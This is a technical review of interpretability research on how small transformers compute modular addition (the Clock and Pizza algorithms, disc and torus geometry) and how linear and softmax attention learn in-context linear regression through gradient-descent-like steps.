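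This trend suggested that a wide enough model might use Pizza even with standard attention. After several tries at a width of 1,024, they found one that did, with a gradient symmetry of 99.5% and a distance irrelevance of 0.156. A model that later became a Clock also showed a Pizza-like pattern early in training, which gradually faded. So the 2023 results suggest that trained attention makes Clock more likely in narrow models but does not guarantee it.

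The plots of the changeover omit most of the networks because they show only those with circular embeddings. Among the one-layer transformers that reached 100% accuracy on new pairs, 34.31% had circular embeddings. With two, three and four layers, the shares were 9.95%, 11.55% and 6.08%. Zhong and colleagues counted embeddings as circular if their four largest principal components, the directions along which the embeddings vary most, were at least 99.5% pure cosine waves on average. They observed lines and looping three-dimensional curves among the rest and left these for later study.

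McCracken and colleagues offer an explanation for the odd shapes. In one of their own networks, for p = 91, the two largest components were waves of frequency 35 and the next two were waves of frequency 8. Plotting two components of the same frequency against each other gave a circle, while plotting two of different frequencies gave a looping curve. The odd shapes can therefore appear when a plot combines components from different circles.

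This doesn't fully explain the low scores, because circularity is calculated for each component separately, and a pure wave of any frequency scores well. But if two circles are almost the same size, principal component analysis can mix their waves within one component, which would lower the network's score even if its circles are good. Some of the excluded networks may therefore use Clock or Pizza, but neither paper establishes how many.

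### One template for both

The first reply, by McCracken and colleagues, describes the computation more coarsely. Their model is the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets one find a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder narrows the answer to a coset, a set of equally spaced candidates, and only one candidate belongs to both sets.

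The theorem does not apply directly to a prime such as 59, which has no factors other than 1 and itself. McCracken and colleagues therefore replace cosets with approximate cosets, sets of numbers that lie close together on one of the network's circles. On the circle with frequency 17, a number's neighbours are 7 more and 7 less than it, because 7 × 17 is one more than a multiple of 59. If the right answer is 5, the two nearest numbers on each side give the set {50, 57, 5, 12, 19}. On the circle with frequency 3, neighbours differ by 20, and the corresponding set is {24, 44, 5, 25, 45}, which shares only 5 with the first set.

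A network adds up the scores from its circles rather than intersecting sets, and the total is highest where the approximate cosets overlap. With the two circles above at equal strength, 5 scores 2. But 26 is three steps from 5 on one circle and four on the other, so it scores 1.86. Adding a third circle with frequency 44 raises the total for 5 to 3 and lowers the total for 26 to 1.33. The frequencies of these three circles are the main ones in the constant-attention network from 2023.

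The researchers prove, with some approximations, that a network with randomly chosen frequencies needs a number of circles that grows with the logarithm of p. Slightly more than ln p circles, or about 4.1 for p = 59, are enough to give the correct answer an even chance of leading every other answer by at least about 16% of its own score. In their experiments, the number of frequencies also grew logarithmically in transformers with constant attention, transformers with trained attention and MLPs with learned embeddings.

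This helps with a puzzle from the work on activation functions, where He and colleagues' network used every possible frequency but Nanda and colleagues' transformer used only a few. McCracken and colleagues found that MLPs with one hidden layer and no learned embeddings use nearly every frequency. They also found that adding either an embedding or another hidden layer sharply reduces the number, though they do not know why.

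They also modelled the individual neurons. In the first MLP layer, almost every neuron's preactivation was close to the sum of a wave in a and a wave of the same frequency in b. When they replaced the neurons with fitted waves, the networks stayed at 100% accuracy over a wide range of learning rates and weight decay. In later layers of deep transformers, they also had to include waves in a + b, the kind that the Clock products create.

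The evidence that networks follow the theorem itself is mixed. With p = 66, networks favoured frequencies that correspond to exact cosets, which McCracken and colleagues consider strong support for their account. But in 100,000 training runs with p = 91, which is also composite, MLPs chose all frequencies about equally often, as they did with the prime 89.

Their template is also too general to decide between Clock and Pizza. It requires a modest number of frequencies, and neurons that respond to approximate cosets around the answer. Both formulas meet these requirements. Any neuron with a wave-shaped preactivation responds to an approximate coset, as the researchers acknowledge in their proof, and they accept that the features "can be computed by very different pizza or clock circuits". So far, their account and that of Zhong and colleagues could both be right.

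### Discs and tori

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues go further in the second reply, arguing that the hidden layers of the two transformers have the same geometry and that the Clock representation does not occur naturally in practice.

Their theorem is about neurons that share a frequency and have preactivations of the form

cos(ωa + φ_L) + cos(ωb + φ_R).

For every input pair, the preactivations of these neurons define a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. If φ_L equals φ_R in each neuron, all the points lie in a plane, and in suitable coordinates their positions are

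(cos ωa + cos ωb, sin ωa + sin ωb).

This is the Pizza midpoint multiplied by 2, so the points fill a disc. If the two phases are independent, the points need four dimensions:

(cos ωa, sin ωa, cos ωb, sin ωb).

They then lie on a torus, the shape of a doughnut's surface, with one circle for a and another for b. Adding the first coordinate to the third and the second to the fourth flattens the torus into the disc.

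A Clock would put the pairs (a, b) on a single circle at the angle ω(a + b). The theorem rules this out, but it does so by assuming a preactivation that contains no products of a wave in a and a wave in b. The case against Clock therefore depends on how well real neurons fit this assumption.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues tested this on the two networks that Zhong and colleagues published with their paper. In each network, two principal components explained more than 99% of the variance in the first-layer neurons of one frequency, meaning that the activations formed a disc. This is surprising for trained attention because Zhong and colleagues' description of Clock does not predict a disc, while their description of Pizza does.

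The percentage also indicates how similar the phases are. If the phases are otherwise spread evenly, the share of the variance outside the disc is the average of sin²(Δ/2), where Δ is the difference between φ_L and φ_R. A share below 1% means the phases typically differ by less than about 11 degrees. If the phases are independent, the average is one half, so four components each explain a quarter of the variance.

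Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found this in MLPs that receive the two embeddings concatenated instead of added. A neuron that receives only the sum E_a + E_b applies the same weights to both numbers, so its phases are equal. When the embeddings are concatenated, the neuron has separate weights for each number, so its phases can differ.

Zhong and colleagues had already found in 2023 that networks with concatenated embeddings had circular embeddings less often, and scores that depended much less on a − b, than networks with added embeddings. Giving the two numbers separate embeddings but still adding them changed little.

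The torus can explain why, because the dependence on a − b averages out over the neurons when the phases vary independently. Separate input phases removed the false peaks from Gromov's quadratic networks in the same way. The resulting scores look like those of the Clock formula even though the network has no attention layer. A high distance irrelevance is therefore not enough to show that attention multiplied the embeddings.

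### Measuring how close the architectures are

Two published networks are too few to establish a general rule, so Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also trained many more, all with one hidden layer and p = 59, and found the input pair that activates each neuron most strongly. When the numbers are relabelled to give the neuron a frequency of 1, this pair lies where a = b if the phases are equal. They also calculated an average position for each neuron, weighted by the strength of its preactivations. They compared the distributions of these positions between architectures using maximum mean discrepancy, a distance that is zero for identical distributions.

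| Architectures compared | Distance, strongest pair | Distance, average position |
|---|---|---|
| Constant and trained attention | 0.034 | 0.021 |
| Constant attention and added embeddings | 0.097 | 0.058 |
| Trained attention and added embeddings | 0.124 | 0.069 |
| Trained attention and concatenated embeddings | 0.172 | 0.195 |
| Constant attention and concatenated embeddings | 0.199 | 0.213 |
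| Added and concatenated embeddings | 0.289 | 0.261 |

Elsewhere, the paper gives slightly different figures for the first row, 0.024 and 0.018. With either set, the two kinds of transformer are closer to each other than to any network without attention. Compared with the constant-attention networks, the trained-attention networks are a little farther from networks that add embeddings and a little closer to those that concatenate them. One would expect this difference if trained attention lets some neurons treat the two numbers differently.

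The number of networks is also unclear. The main text mentions 703 networks from the four architectures, which sounds like a total, but two appendices give 703 for each architecture, or 2,812 in all. The second reading is more likely, since the appendices describe the experiment in detail and 703 can't be divided equally among four architectures.

A separate test counted the holes in the cloud of points at each layer, using 100 networks for each architecture and depth. A disc has no hole, a circle has one, and a torus encloses a hollow space and has two independent loops. In both kinds of transformer, the cloud was usually a disc at the first layer and a disc or a circle at later layers. In networks with concatenated embeddings, it changed directly from a torus to a circle.

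### How far the reply succeeds

The original measures still separate the two kinds of attention. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recalculated them for their own networks, using every combination of a, b and c rather than a sample of 100, as Zhong and colleagues had. The distance between constant and trained attention was 0.775 for gradient symmetry and 0.208 for distance irrelevance. In the text of their appendix, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues describe the architectures as very close on these measures, but in its table they label the first difference "very strong" and the second "moderate".

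These distances compare whole networks instead of neurons, so they are not directly comparable with the ones in the table above. The two groups overlap, so neither measure can always identify a single network's architecture. The trained-attention networks were especially varied. This weakens the idea of two clearly separate algorithms, but doesn't show that the type of attention makes no difference.

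The same appendix also concludes that both kinds of transformer are far from vector addition. On gradient symmetry, the constant-attention transformers were at a distance of 1.27 from the networks that add embeddings, and the trained-attention transformers were at 0.97. This is hard to reconcile with the main text, which presents all three architectures as nearly the same.

The training settings are another weakness. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00075 for trained attention and 0.00025 for constant attention, and a penalty on large weights that was 25 times as strong for trained attention. Their comparison therefore changes more than the attention layer, which could either hide or create a difference. The settings also differ from those of Zhong and colleagues, who trained on all the examples at once with much stronger weight decay, so the new networks don't replicate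 the old ones. The analysis of the two published networks avoids this problem, but it covers only one network of each kind.

The two sides also look at different parts of the network. Zhong and colleagues define Pizza by its output pattern, the factor |cos(ω(a − b)/2)| in the scores, because many different circuits can produce it. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues mainly study the first layer's preactivations, and they infer from the disc that the final scores must depend on a − b. Yet the trained-attention network where they found the disc is the one with a distance irrelevance of 0.85.

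A small departure from the disc may explain part of this. They report that some neurons in networks with trained attention, though not most, also contain a wave in a + b, and they describe attention as a weak nonlinearity. If such waves formed a Clock circle that accounted for 1% of the variance, its radius would be about 0.14, compared with 2 for the disc. With p = 59, the Pizza signal for the pairs closest to opposite is only 0.05 from the centre, so the Clock signal would be almost three times as large. It could therefore determine the answer for the pairs on which Pizza is weakest. It would not make the scores equally high for all pairs, so it cannot be the whole explanation.

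Counting holes doesn't resolve the question either. On one circle, the Clock formula puts all the scores on a thin ring, while the Pizza formula puts them on a wide ring with a tiny hole, whose radius is 2.7% of the outer radius for p = 59. Both shapes have one hole, so the test can't distinguish them. When the test found discs in the scores, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues attributed this to its difficulty in detecting small holes. That is reasonable, but the Pizza formula also predicts a very small hole.

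The two sides agree about the outputs and, at a coarse level, about the algorithm. The first layer has nearly the same geometry in transformers with constant and trained attention, which counts against the claim that trained attention adds the angles before the MLP. The geometry of the scores still differs, and the steps that produce the scores may differ too. The training path has been studied less, but the Pizza-like pattern that faded during training suggests that the two kinds of transformer may start out alike and diverge later.

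*Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, a shorter paper by Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, who also wrote the reply, comes close to a compromise. They report that both kinds of transformer contain Pizza-like neurons in the first layer and Clock-like waves in later layers and in the scores, and they regard Clock and Pizza as instances of one mechanism. In a one-layer transformer, the Clock-like waves would then come mostly from the MLP.

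Part of the disagreement may come from different uses of the name Clock. Zhong and colleagues assign the multiplication in Clock to attention, whereas *Modular addition without black-boxes* assigns it to the MLP. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026), which still uses Clock as the standard description of the trained transformer, describes attention and the MLP as jointly combining the coordinates. A disc in the preactivations contradicts only the version in which attention has already produced the product. If the MLP multiplies, a network could start from a disc or a torus and still add angles. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), a study of modular multiplication, cites both the view that Clock and Pizza are different algorithms and the approximate Chinese Remainder account that unifies them, without choosing between the two views.

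On tasks with longer inputs, trained attention may serve a different purpose, which is to select the relevant inputs. *Assign and Add* (2026) studies a transformer that adds numbers given either directly or as variables. In its second layer, attention picks out the relevant positions, then the value and output matrices and the MLP add the numbers. The preactivations in that MLP closely match the known periodic form. The addition could therefore resemble that of a constant-attention network, but constant attention could not select the numbers to add.

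## What linear attention learns from examples in a prompt

Constant attention cannot favour the positions that matter for a particular question, but linear attention, whose weights are the query-key scores themselves, can. Most theoretical results about linear attention concern in-context linear regression, in which each prompt contains N inputs with labels, followed by a query whose label is missing:

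x₁ x₂ … x_N x_q

y₁ y₂ … y_N 0

Each column is one position in the sequence. The labels follow a hidden linear rule, yₙ = w·xₙ, and the right answer for the query is w·x_q. Every prompt has a new random w, so training cannot store the rule in the weights. The network has to infer w from the examples while its weights stay fixed, which is what "in-context" means.

Suppose the input (1, 0) has label 1 and the input (0, 1) has label 2. The rule is then w = (1, 2), and the right answer for the query (3, 0) is 3.

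### One layer as one step of gradient descent

Let the key and query matrices keep the input part of each column and discard the label. The score between example n and the query is then xₙ·x_q. Let the value matrix do the opposite, keeping only the label and multiplying it by a number η. With the usual division by N, the layer outputs

ŷ = η · (1/N) Σₙ yₙ (xₙ·x_q).

The query's own column adds nothing, because its label is zero.

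Now fit a linear model u to the same examples by gradient descent, with the loss (1/2N) Σₙ (u·xₙ − yₙ)². Starting from u = 0, the gradient is −(1/N) Σₙ yₙxₙ, so one step of size η leads to

u₁ = (η/N) Σₙ yₙxₙ.

This model's prediction for the query is u₁·x_q, which is the layer's output. The layer never computes u₁ separately, but gets the same number by multiplying in a different order. This construction comes from *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022).

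In the example, the products of label and score are 1 × 3 and 2 × 0, and their average is 1.5. With step size 1 the layer predicts 1.5, and with step size 2 it predicts 3, the right answer. (With softmax, the weights would sum to one, so the same layer would output a weighted average of the labels.)

A step size of 2 does not suit every prompt. If both examples were (1, 0) with label 1, the average would be 3 and the layer would predict 6, twice the right answer. Least-squares regression avoids this error by correcting for how the inputs in the prompt vary. A single linear layer can't make that correction because its weights fix one step size for all prompts. It also uses the examples only through the average β = (1/N) Σₙ yₙxₙ, which limits what it can retrieve about any one of them.

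### What training finds

Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on prompts of ten examples, with ten-dimensional inputs drawn from a uniform distribution. Its loss matched that of one gradient step with the best step size, and its predictions were nearly identical. The trained weights also matched weights constructed to perform that step, apart from rescalings that leave the output unchanged. Interpolating between the two sets of weights did not change the loss, so the agreement extends to the circuit as well as the outputs.

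*One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma, 2023) proves that no setting of the layer's weights does better than one step of gradient descent. The proof assumes Gaussian inputs with equal variance in all directions, and labels that are a linear function of the inputs, with Gaussian coefficients w, plus Gaussian noise. The best predictor for such data is ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients. Ridge regression inverts a matrix that depends on the inputs in the prompt, and one linear attention layer cannot do this.

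Mahankali and colleagues prove that the layer's expected error is a constant plus the average squared distance between the linear model the layer implies and the ridge solution. Gaussian inputs have the same distribution after any rotation, so replacing the ridge solution with a fixed multiple of Σₙ yₙxₙ changes the error only by another constant. The layer can produce that multiple exactly, so at the optimum it performs one step of gradient descent.

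Training does not necessarily reach an optimum, but Mahankali and colleagues cite a 2023 proof by Ruiqi Zhang, Frei and Bartlett that gradient training of one such layer converges to it.

*Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (Ahn, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) gives the best step size for labels without noise. For N examples with D-dimensional inputs of variance one, it is N/(N + D + 1). With two examples in two dimensions this is 0.4, so the optimal layer would predict only 0.6 in the worked example. The best step is this small because a larger one would overshoot badly on prompts whose input vectors happen to be long or to point the same way. With 100 examples in two dimensions, the best step size is 0.97.

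The layer is also much less accurate than least squares on short prompts. Even with the best step size, its error is (D + 1)/(N + D + 1) of the error from always predicting zero. In two dimensions, that is 60% for two examples and 3% for 100. Least squares would make no error in either case, since two noiseless examples almost always determine w. In their paper on linear attention, Zhang and colleagues describe the trained layer as approximately performing least-squares regression, which is accurate only for long prompts.

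### Inputs that vary unevenly

If the inputs vary more in some directions than in others, a plain gradient step points in the wrong direction. Suppose the two input coordinates have variances 4 and 1, with w = (1, 2) as before. In a long prompt, β is close to (4, 2), because each coordinate of w is multiplied by the variance of the corresponding input coordinate. Changing the step size scales both coordinates equally, so it can't turn (4, 2) into (1, 2). Dividing the first coordinate by 4 and the second by 1 gives (1, 2), and a matrix that rescales the gradient in this way is called a preconditioner.

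Ahn and colleagues proved that the best single layer takes one preconditioned step,

ŷ = βᵀ (Σ + (Σ + tr(Σ) I)/N)⁻¹ x_q,

where Σ is the covariance of the inputs and tr(Σ) is the sum of their variances. For long prompts the matrix approaches Σ⁻¹, and for short ones the extra terms shrink the prediction. The preconditioner reflects the training distribution, not the prompt at hand. If a new prompt had variances 1 and 4 instead, the layer in the example would turn w = (1, 2) into roughly (0.25, 8).

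A stack of layers can take several steps, but each layer must also replace the examples' labels with the errors that remain. With step size 1 in the worked example, the first layer predicts 1.5 and reduces the labels from 1 and 2 to 0.5 and 1. The second layer uses these as its labels and adds 0.75, bringing the prediction to 2.25. A third layer brings it to 2.625.

Ahn and colleagues show that when the layers of a linear attention model change only the labels, each layer performs exactly one step of preconditioned gradient descent. Their guarantees about which steps are best become weaker as layers are added.

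| Result | Inputs | Hidden rule | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahankali and colleagues, one layer | Gaussian, covariance I | Gaussian, covariance I, noisy labels | One plain step is optimal |
| Mahankali and colleagues, one layer | Gaussian, covariance Σ | Gaussian, covariance Σ⁻¹, noisy labels | One step with preconditioner Σ⁻¹ is optimal |
| Mahankali and colleagues, one layer | Gaussian, covariance I | Random nonlinear function, noisy labels | One plain step is optimal |
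| Ahn and colleagues, one layer | Gaussian, covariance Σ | Gaussian, covariance I | One preconditioned step, as in the formula above, is optimal |
| Ahn and colleagues, two restricted layers | Gaussian, covariance I | Gaussian, covariance I | Two steps with a separate step size for each coordinate are optimal |
| Ahn and colleagues, any number of restricted layers | Gaussian, covariance Σ | Gaussian, covariance Σ⁻¹ | Steps with multiples of Σ⁻¹ can have a gradient arbitrarily close to zero |

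The last guarantee is much weaker than the others, because a point with almost no gradient need not be the best one. Experiments suggest that the point training reaches is good, though. Ahn and colleagues trained three-layer stacks on prompts with 20 examples of five-dimensional inputs. The loss fell almost to zero, and each layer's preconditioner approached a multiple of Σ⁻¹. When they also let the layers change the inputs, the trained stacks rescaled the inputs between steps to vary more evenly, which makes later steps more effective.

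The optimal layer fits a linear function to the examples even when a nonlinear function generates the labels, which is a reason not to infer too much from the learned algorithm. This result requires that the distribution of functions stay the same under rotations of the input and under a change of sign, as it does for neural networks with random Gaussian weights in the first and last layers. Mahankali and colleagues attribute the result to the architecture, which probably cannot use any more complex structure in the labels.

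Ahn and colleagues also analyzed a layer that applies a ReLU to each score. For Gaussian inputs with equal variance, and with one row of the merged key-query matrix fixed at zero, the optimal weights have the same form as in linear attention. For long prompts, however, the step size approaches 2 instead of 1, because the ReLU discards the examples with negative scores, which are about half of the total. With these step sizes, the two layers predict nearly the same value over many examples, but they can disagree on a short prompt. If the query in the worked example is (−3, 0), the scores are −3 and 0, so the ReLU layer predicts 0 whatever its step size. The linear layer with step size 2 correctly predicts −3.

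### Merged and separate key and query matrices

Merging the key and query matrices doesn't change the best predictor, but it replaces a series of drops in the loss with a single drop, for reasons Zhang and colleagues show in their equations.

With merged matrices, head h contributes

vₕ βᵀUₕx_q,

where the number vₕ comes from the value matrix and Uₕ is the merged key-query matrix. Each update to Uₕ is proportional to vₕ, and each update to vₕ depends on Uₕ. If both start small, they grow slowly at first and the loss stays on a plateau. Once vₕ has grown, every entry of Uₕ receives substantial updates, including entries that are still close to zero. The network can therefore learn all directions of the data without another long wait, and the loss drops once.

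Zhang and colleagues derived the layer's whole training path for inputs with equal variance in all directions and very small starting weights. Throughout training, the layer performs a plain gradient step, and its step size rises along an S-shaped curve from almost zero to N/(N + D + 1), the optimum that Ahn and colleagues found.

With separate matrices in their simplest form, each head has one key vector kₕ and one query vector qₕ, and it contributes

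vₕ (β·kₕ)(qₕ·x_q).

Three small factors now have to grow together. Suppose that all three have size s and that both vectors point in a direction where the inputs have variance λ. Early in training, s follows

τ ds/dt = λ²s²,

where τ is the inverse of the learning rate. From a starting size s₀, the head needs a time of about τ/(λ²s₀) to become large. If one direction has variance 0.4 and another 0.3, and their heads start at the same size, the second head is only 2.3 times its starting size when the first takes off. A direction with variance 0.1 takes 16 times as long as one with variance 0.4.

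The heads therefore learn one direction after another, starting with the one in which the inputs vary most. Between drops in the loss, the network stays near a resting point, where the active heads have fitted their directions and the other heads' weights are too small to change quickly. There is one resting point for each subset of the D directions, or 2^D in all, but training from small weights passes near only D + 1 of them. With merged matrices, the only resting points are zero weights and the optimal solutions.

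The cruder regression on the intermediate plateaus is called principal component regression. In the earlier example of a long prompt with variances 4 and 1 and w = (1, 2), the right answer for the query (3, 1) is 5. On the first plateau, the network predicts roughly 0. After the first drop, it uses only the first coordinate and predicts 3, and after the second it predicts 5.

For a simulation with prompts of 31 examples and directions with variances 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the theory predicts successive loss plateaus at 1, 0.64, 0.38 and 0.21 and a final loss of 0.14. With very long prompts, each drop in loss would equal the variance of the direction learned, and the final loss would be zero.

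Separate key and query matrices produce fewer plateaus when each head has several key and query vectors. The vectors in a head share one value weight, and once that weight has grown, the remaining vectors learn quickly. With eight-dimensional inputs, Zhang and colleagues saw eight plateaus with one vector pair per head, four clear ones with two pairs, and two with four pairs. Practical transformers usually divide their dimensions among many heads, so they are closer to the stepwise case than a single head with full-sized matrices would be.

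This may explain why *Spin glass model of in-context learning* found similar training curves for merged and separate matrices when data were scarce. Its model probably had only one full-sized head, for which the rule predicts a single clear plateau. The training curve also depends on the size of the starting weights. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, larger starting weights shortened every plateau, and with the largest the loss simply decayed exponentially.

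Other simplifications remove the plateaus or the search for directions. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* merges the key and query matrices and fixes the value matrix, so only the merged matrix is trained. The layer's prediction is then linear in the trained weights, and each independent combination of weights approaches its final value exponentially, with no initial plateau. This allows an exact solution for a finite set of training prompts. If there are fewer prompts than weights, some combinations receive no gradient and keep their random starting values unless weight decay removes them.

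*The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) keeps the matrices separate but initializes them as multiples of the identity matrix. Training then only rescales features along fixed directions, whereas randomly initialized heads must first find those directions. Theorists still merge the matrices even when they know of the difference. For example, *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention* (2026) notes that the merged and separate versions can follow markedly different paths, then uses the merged one.

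### A different optimizer

The stepwise path also depends on the training method. The results of Zhang and colleagues assume gradient descent with very small steps, but developers train large models with other optimizers, such as Muon, which DeepSeek used for its V4 model. Muon splits the update of each weight matrix into independent directions and gives them all the same strength, so weak directions grow as fast as strong ones.

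In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) analyzed a simplified version of Muon without momentum on the same linear attention task. They assumed one head per input dimension and starting weights that already line up with the principal directions. Under these conditions, all heads learn at once and the plateaus disappear.

Each head's value, key and query factors now grow in proportion to time t, so their product grows as t³. In long prompts, a direction with variance λ is fully learned when this product reaches 1/λ, which takes time proportional to λ^(−1/3). A direction with variance 0.1 takes only 1.6 times as long to learn as one with variance 0.4, compared with 16 times as long under gradient descent.

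The half-trained network also implements a different algorithm. Since the product is t³ in every direction, the layer takes a plain gradient step whose size grows during training, until the direction with the largest variance reaches its final value. It never performs principal component regression. The final predictor is the same with both optimizers, so the difference matters mainly when training stops early or when a task has several solutions.

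Dragutinović and colleagues tested the second possibility on a small softmax transformer with two layers and two heads per layer. The task was to continue sequences that cycle through the numbers 1 to 8 in steps of a fixed size. The training sequences used steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3, and the test sequences used steps of −2. After training with stochastic gradient descent, the transformer handled −2 almost as well as 2 and relied mostly on one head. After training with Muon, it did poorly on −2 and relied on its heads more equally.

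This task doesn't involve regression, so the experiment doesn't test the λ^(−1/3) law. It does support the broader claim that the order of learning affects what a softmax transformer learns. Muon's result improved when the researchers made the weights learn in sequence, but not when they changed the order of the training data.

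## When softmax attention learns the same regression method

Linear attention can take a gradient step because it multiplies each label by a score of any size and either sign. A softmax head has positive weights that sum to one, so it returns a weighted average of the labels. In the worked example, the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) have labels 1 and 2, and the query (3, 0) gives them scores of 3 and 0. At unit scale, the softmax weights are 0.953 and 0.047, so the head predicts 0.953 × 1 + 0.047 × 2 ≈ 1.05. The right answer is 3, which the head can't produce with any scores because a weighted average of 1 and 2 can't exceed 2.

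The value matrix can multiply the average by a constant, but no single constant is right for every query. A factor of 2.86 gives the right answer for (3, 0). With that factor, the head outputs 4.3 instead of 0 for (0, 0), where the two scores are equal, and 5.6 instead of −3 for (−3, 0). The layer has to remove the average label and keep the part that depends on the query, which it can do with a second head.

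### Heads of opposite sign

Suppose one head multiplies its scores by a small positive number γ, and another multiplies them by −γ. The first head favours examples that point the same way as the query, and the second favours those that point away from it. The layer then adds μ times the first head's average and subtracts μ times the second's, so whatever the two averages share cancels. For small γ, the exponential of γs is close to 1 + γs, and example n has a weight of approximately

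(1/N) [1 ± γ(xₙ − x̄)·x_q]

in the two heads, where x̄ is the mean input in the prompt. The prediction becomes

ŷ ≈ (2μγ/N) Σₙ yₙ (xₙ − x̄)·x_q.

This is one gradient step of size 2μγ, as in linear attention, except that it first subtracts the mean from the inputs. The subtraction arises because softmax normalizes the weights to sum to one, so an example can gain weight only if others lose it.

He, Pan and colleagues (2025) found in *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* that ordinary training produces such pairs. They trained one layer of softmax attention from random starting weights, on prompts of 40 examples with five-dimensional Gaussian inputs and label noise of variance 0.1. In every head, the product of the key and query matrices became a multiple of the identity on the inputs, so the scores were ω xₙ·x_q for some number ω. The output matrix multiplies the head's result, and its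 product with the value matrix kept only the label, scaled by a number μ. Each head's behaviour therefore depended only on ω and μ, which always had the same sign.

With two heads, ω was about 0.13 in one and −0.13 in the other, and μ was about 3.5 and −3.5. With four heads, one was positive, two were negative and shared the opposite role, and the fourth's weights shrank to nearly zero. The four-head model computed the same predictor as the two-head model. The step size 2μγ was 0.89, close to the best value of 0.88 that He and colleagues derive from 1/(1 + (1 + ν)D/N), where ν is the noise variance. This algorithm nearly matches that of linear attention, but the circuit needs two heads instead of one.

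The analysis also explains how the pattern arises. While the weights are small, ω and μ in each head push each other toward their own sign, so their signs come to match. The μ values across all heads approach a sum of zero, because any other sum would add a multiple of the average label to the prediction. Later, the ω values reach a common size, γ. In the two-head experiment, γ rose and then fell while μ kept growing. According to the theory, the loss keeps improving as γ approaches zero with 2μγ held fixed. The optimum would need an infinite μ, so training can only approach it, and the final γ depends somewhat on the training settings.

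### Why one head does worse

A single head settles on different values, with ω about 0.52 and μ about 1.42. An approximate formula for the loss shows why. Apart from the label noise, it is

(1 − μω)² + ((1 + ν)/N) μ² exp(Dω²).

The first term is small when the product μω is near 1. The second measures random error from the finite prompt. A small ω requires a large μ, which magnifies the average label, while a large ω makes the exponential concentrate the weight on a few examples. For a given product, the best balance between these two effects is at ω = 1/√D, or 0.45 in five dimensions, which is roughly the value reached in training.

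Two opposite heads avoid this compromise because the average label cancels, so γ can shrink. In the formula, this reduces the random error by a factor of e, or about 2.7, for the same step size. At 40 examples, the best loss above the noise level is about 0.27 for one head and 0.12 for two. In the experiments, all networks with two or more heads had almost the same error, and a single head did worse. None of them matched ridge regression, and linear attention doesn't either.

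### What centring changes

On short prompts, the centred step can differ widely from the plain one. In the worked example, the mean input is (0.5, 0.5), so the centred scores are 1.5 and −1.5. With step size 1 and a vanishingly small γ, the two heads predict (1 × 1.5 − 2 × 1.5)/2 = −0.75, while the plain step predicts 1.5. At γ = 0.13, the exact softmax result is −0.74. Both the centred and plain predictions are far from 3, and they have opposite signs.

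Centring discards the overall level of the labels, so the prediction would stay at −0.75 if both labels rose by 10. Only the difference between the examples remains. The label increases from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and the query lies in the opposite direction. For a rule that passes through the origin, the level also carries information, and the plain step uses it.

The gap shrinks quickly as prompts get longer. For independent Gaussian inputs of variance one and noiseless labels of variance one, the mean squared difference between the two predictions at step size 1 is (D + 2)/N². With two examples in two dimensions it is 1, as large as the variance of the labels, but with 40 examples in five dimensions it is 0.004. This is why the error curves of the trained networks, the plain step and the centred step coincide in He and colleagues' plots. The networks' step cannot be identified from these curves,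 so the evidence for centring comes from the weights.

The exponential itself matters little here. He and colleagues replaced it with 1 + Cz, (1 + Cz)² and 1 + tanh z, and kept the division by the sum. Two-head networks again formed pairs of heads with opposite signs. They learned the same method, but their step sizes differed by up to 15%, from 0.88 for the linear function to between 1.00 and 1.01 for the others. The training paths varied more. When the inputs were correlated, the heads still had opposite signs, but the key-query matrix was no longer a multiple of the identity because it had learned a preconditioner, as linear attention does.

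The same construction lets 2H softmax heads imitate any linear attention layer with H heads as closely as desired, provided the tokens average to zero. The softmax version also handles changes in prompt length better, because softmax divides by a sum that grows with the number of examples. He and colleagues trained networks on prompts with 40 examples and tested them on prompts with 10 to 100. The error of softmax attention kept falling as examples were added, while that of linear attention rose beyond 40. The linear network's learned weights included the factor 1/40, which makes the step 2.5 times too large at 100 examples. A linear layer that divides by the actual prompt length should largely avoid this problem.

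### Endless Gaussian prompts

With a long enough prompt of the right kind, even a single softmax head computes a linear function of the query. Boursier and Boyer (2026), in *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime*, start from a known formula for tokens drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean m and covariance Γ. As the number of tokens grows, the output for a query token z approaches

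W_V (m + Γ W_Kᵀ W_Q z).

To see why, suppose the tokens are single numbers drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, so their density is proportional to exp(−t²/2). If a query gives token t a score of 2t, the softmax weights multiply this density by exp(2t), which makes it proportional to exp(−(t − 2)²/2). This is the same bell curve centered at 2, so the weighted average is 2. More generally, a score of a·t centers the curve at a, so the output grows in proportion to the query. The derivation works only because multiplying a Gaussian by the exponential of a linear score shifts it without changing its shape.

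In linear regression with rule w, the covariance between a token's input and its label is Σw, where Σ is the covariance of the inputs. A head whose key-query matrix is uΣ⁻¹ on the inputs, and whose value matrix multiplies the label by v, therefore outputs uv w·x_q, which is correct when uv = 1. Linear attention reaches the same preconditioned step when prompts are long. If the data are centred, the average label also tends to zero, so the second head is no longer needed.

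This is consistent with the averaging limit, because an infinitely long Gaussian prompt contains tokens of every size and so has no largest label to limit the average. Convergence may be slow, however, because large tokens are rare. In the one-number example, a slope of a = 2 relies on tokens around 2, and about one token in 44 is larger than that. A slope of 5 relies on tokens around 5, and only about one in 3.5 million is larger.

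Boursier and Boyer prove that the mean squared difference between the output at N tokens and its limit is at most C ln(N)/N^c, where the constants depend on the dimension, the weights and the spread of the tokens. The bound establishes convergence but gives no practical prompt length. In its explicit version, with a spread of 1 and a key-query matrix of norm 1, the slowest term shrinks as N^(−1/192), apart from a logarithmic factor. Halving N^(−1/192) would take 2¹⁹² times as many tokens.

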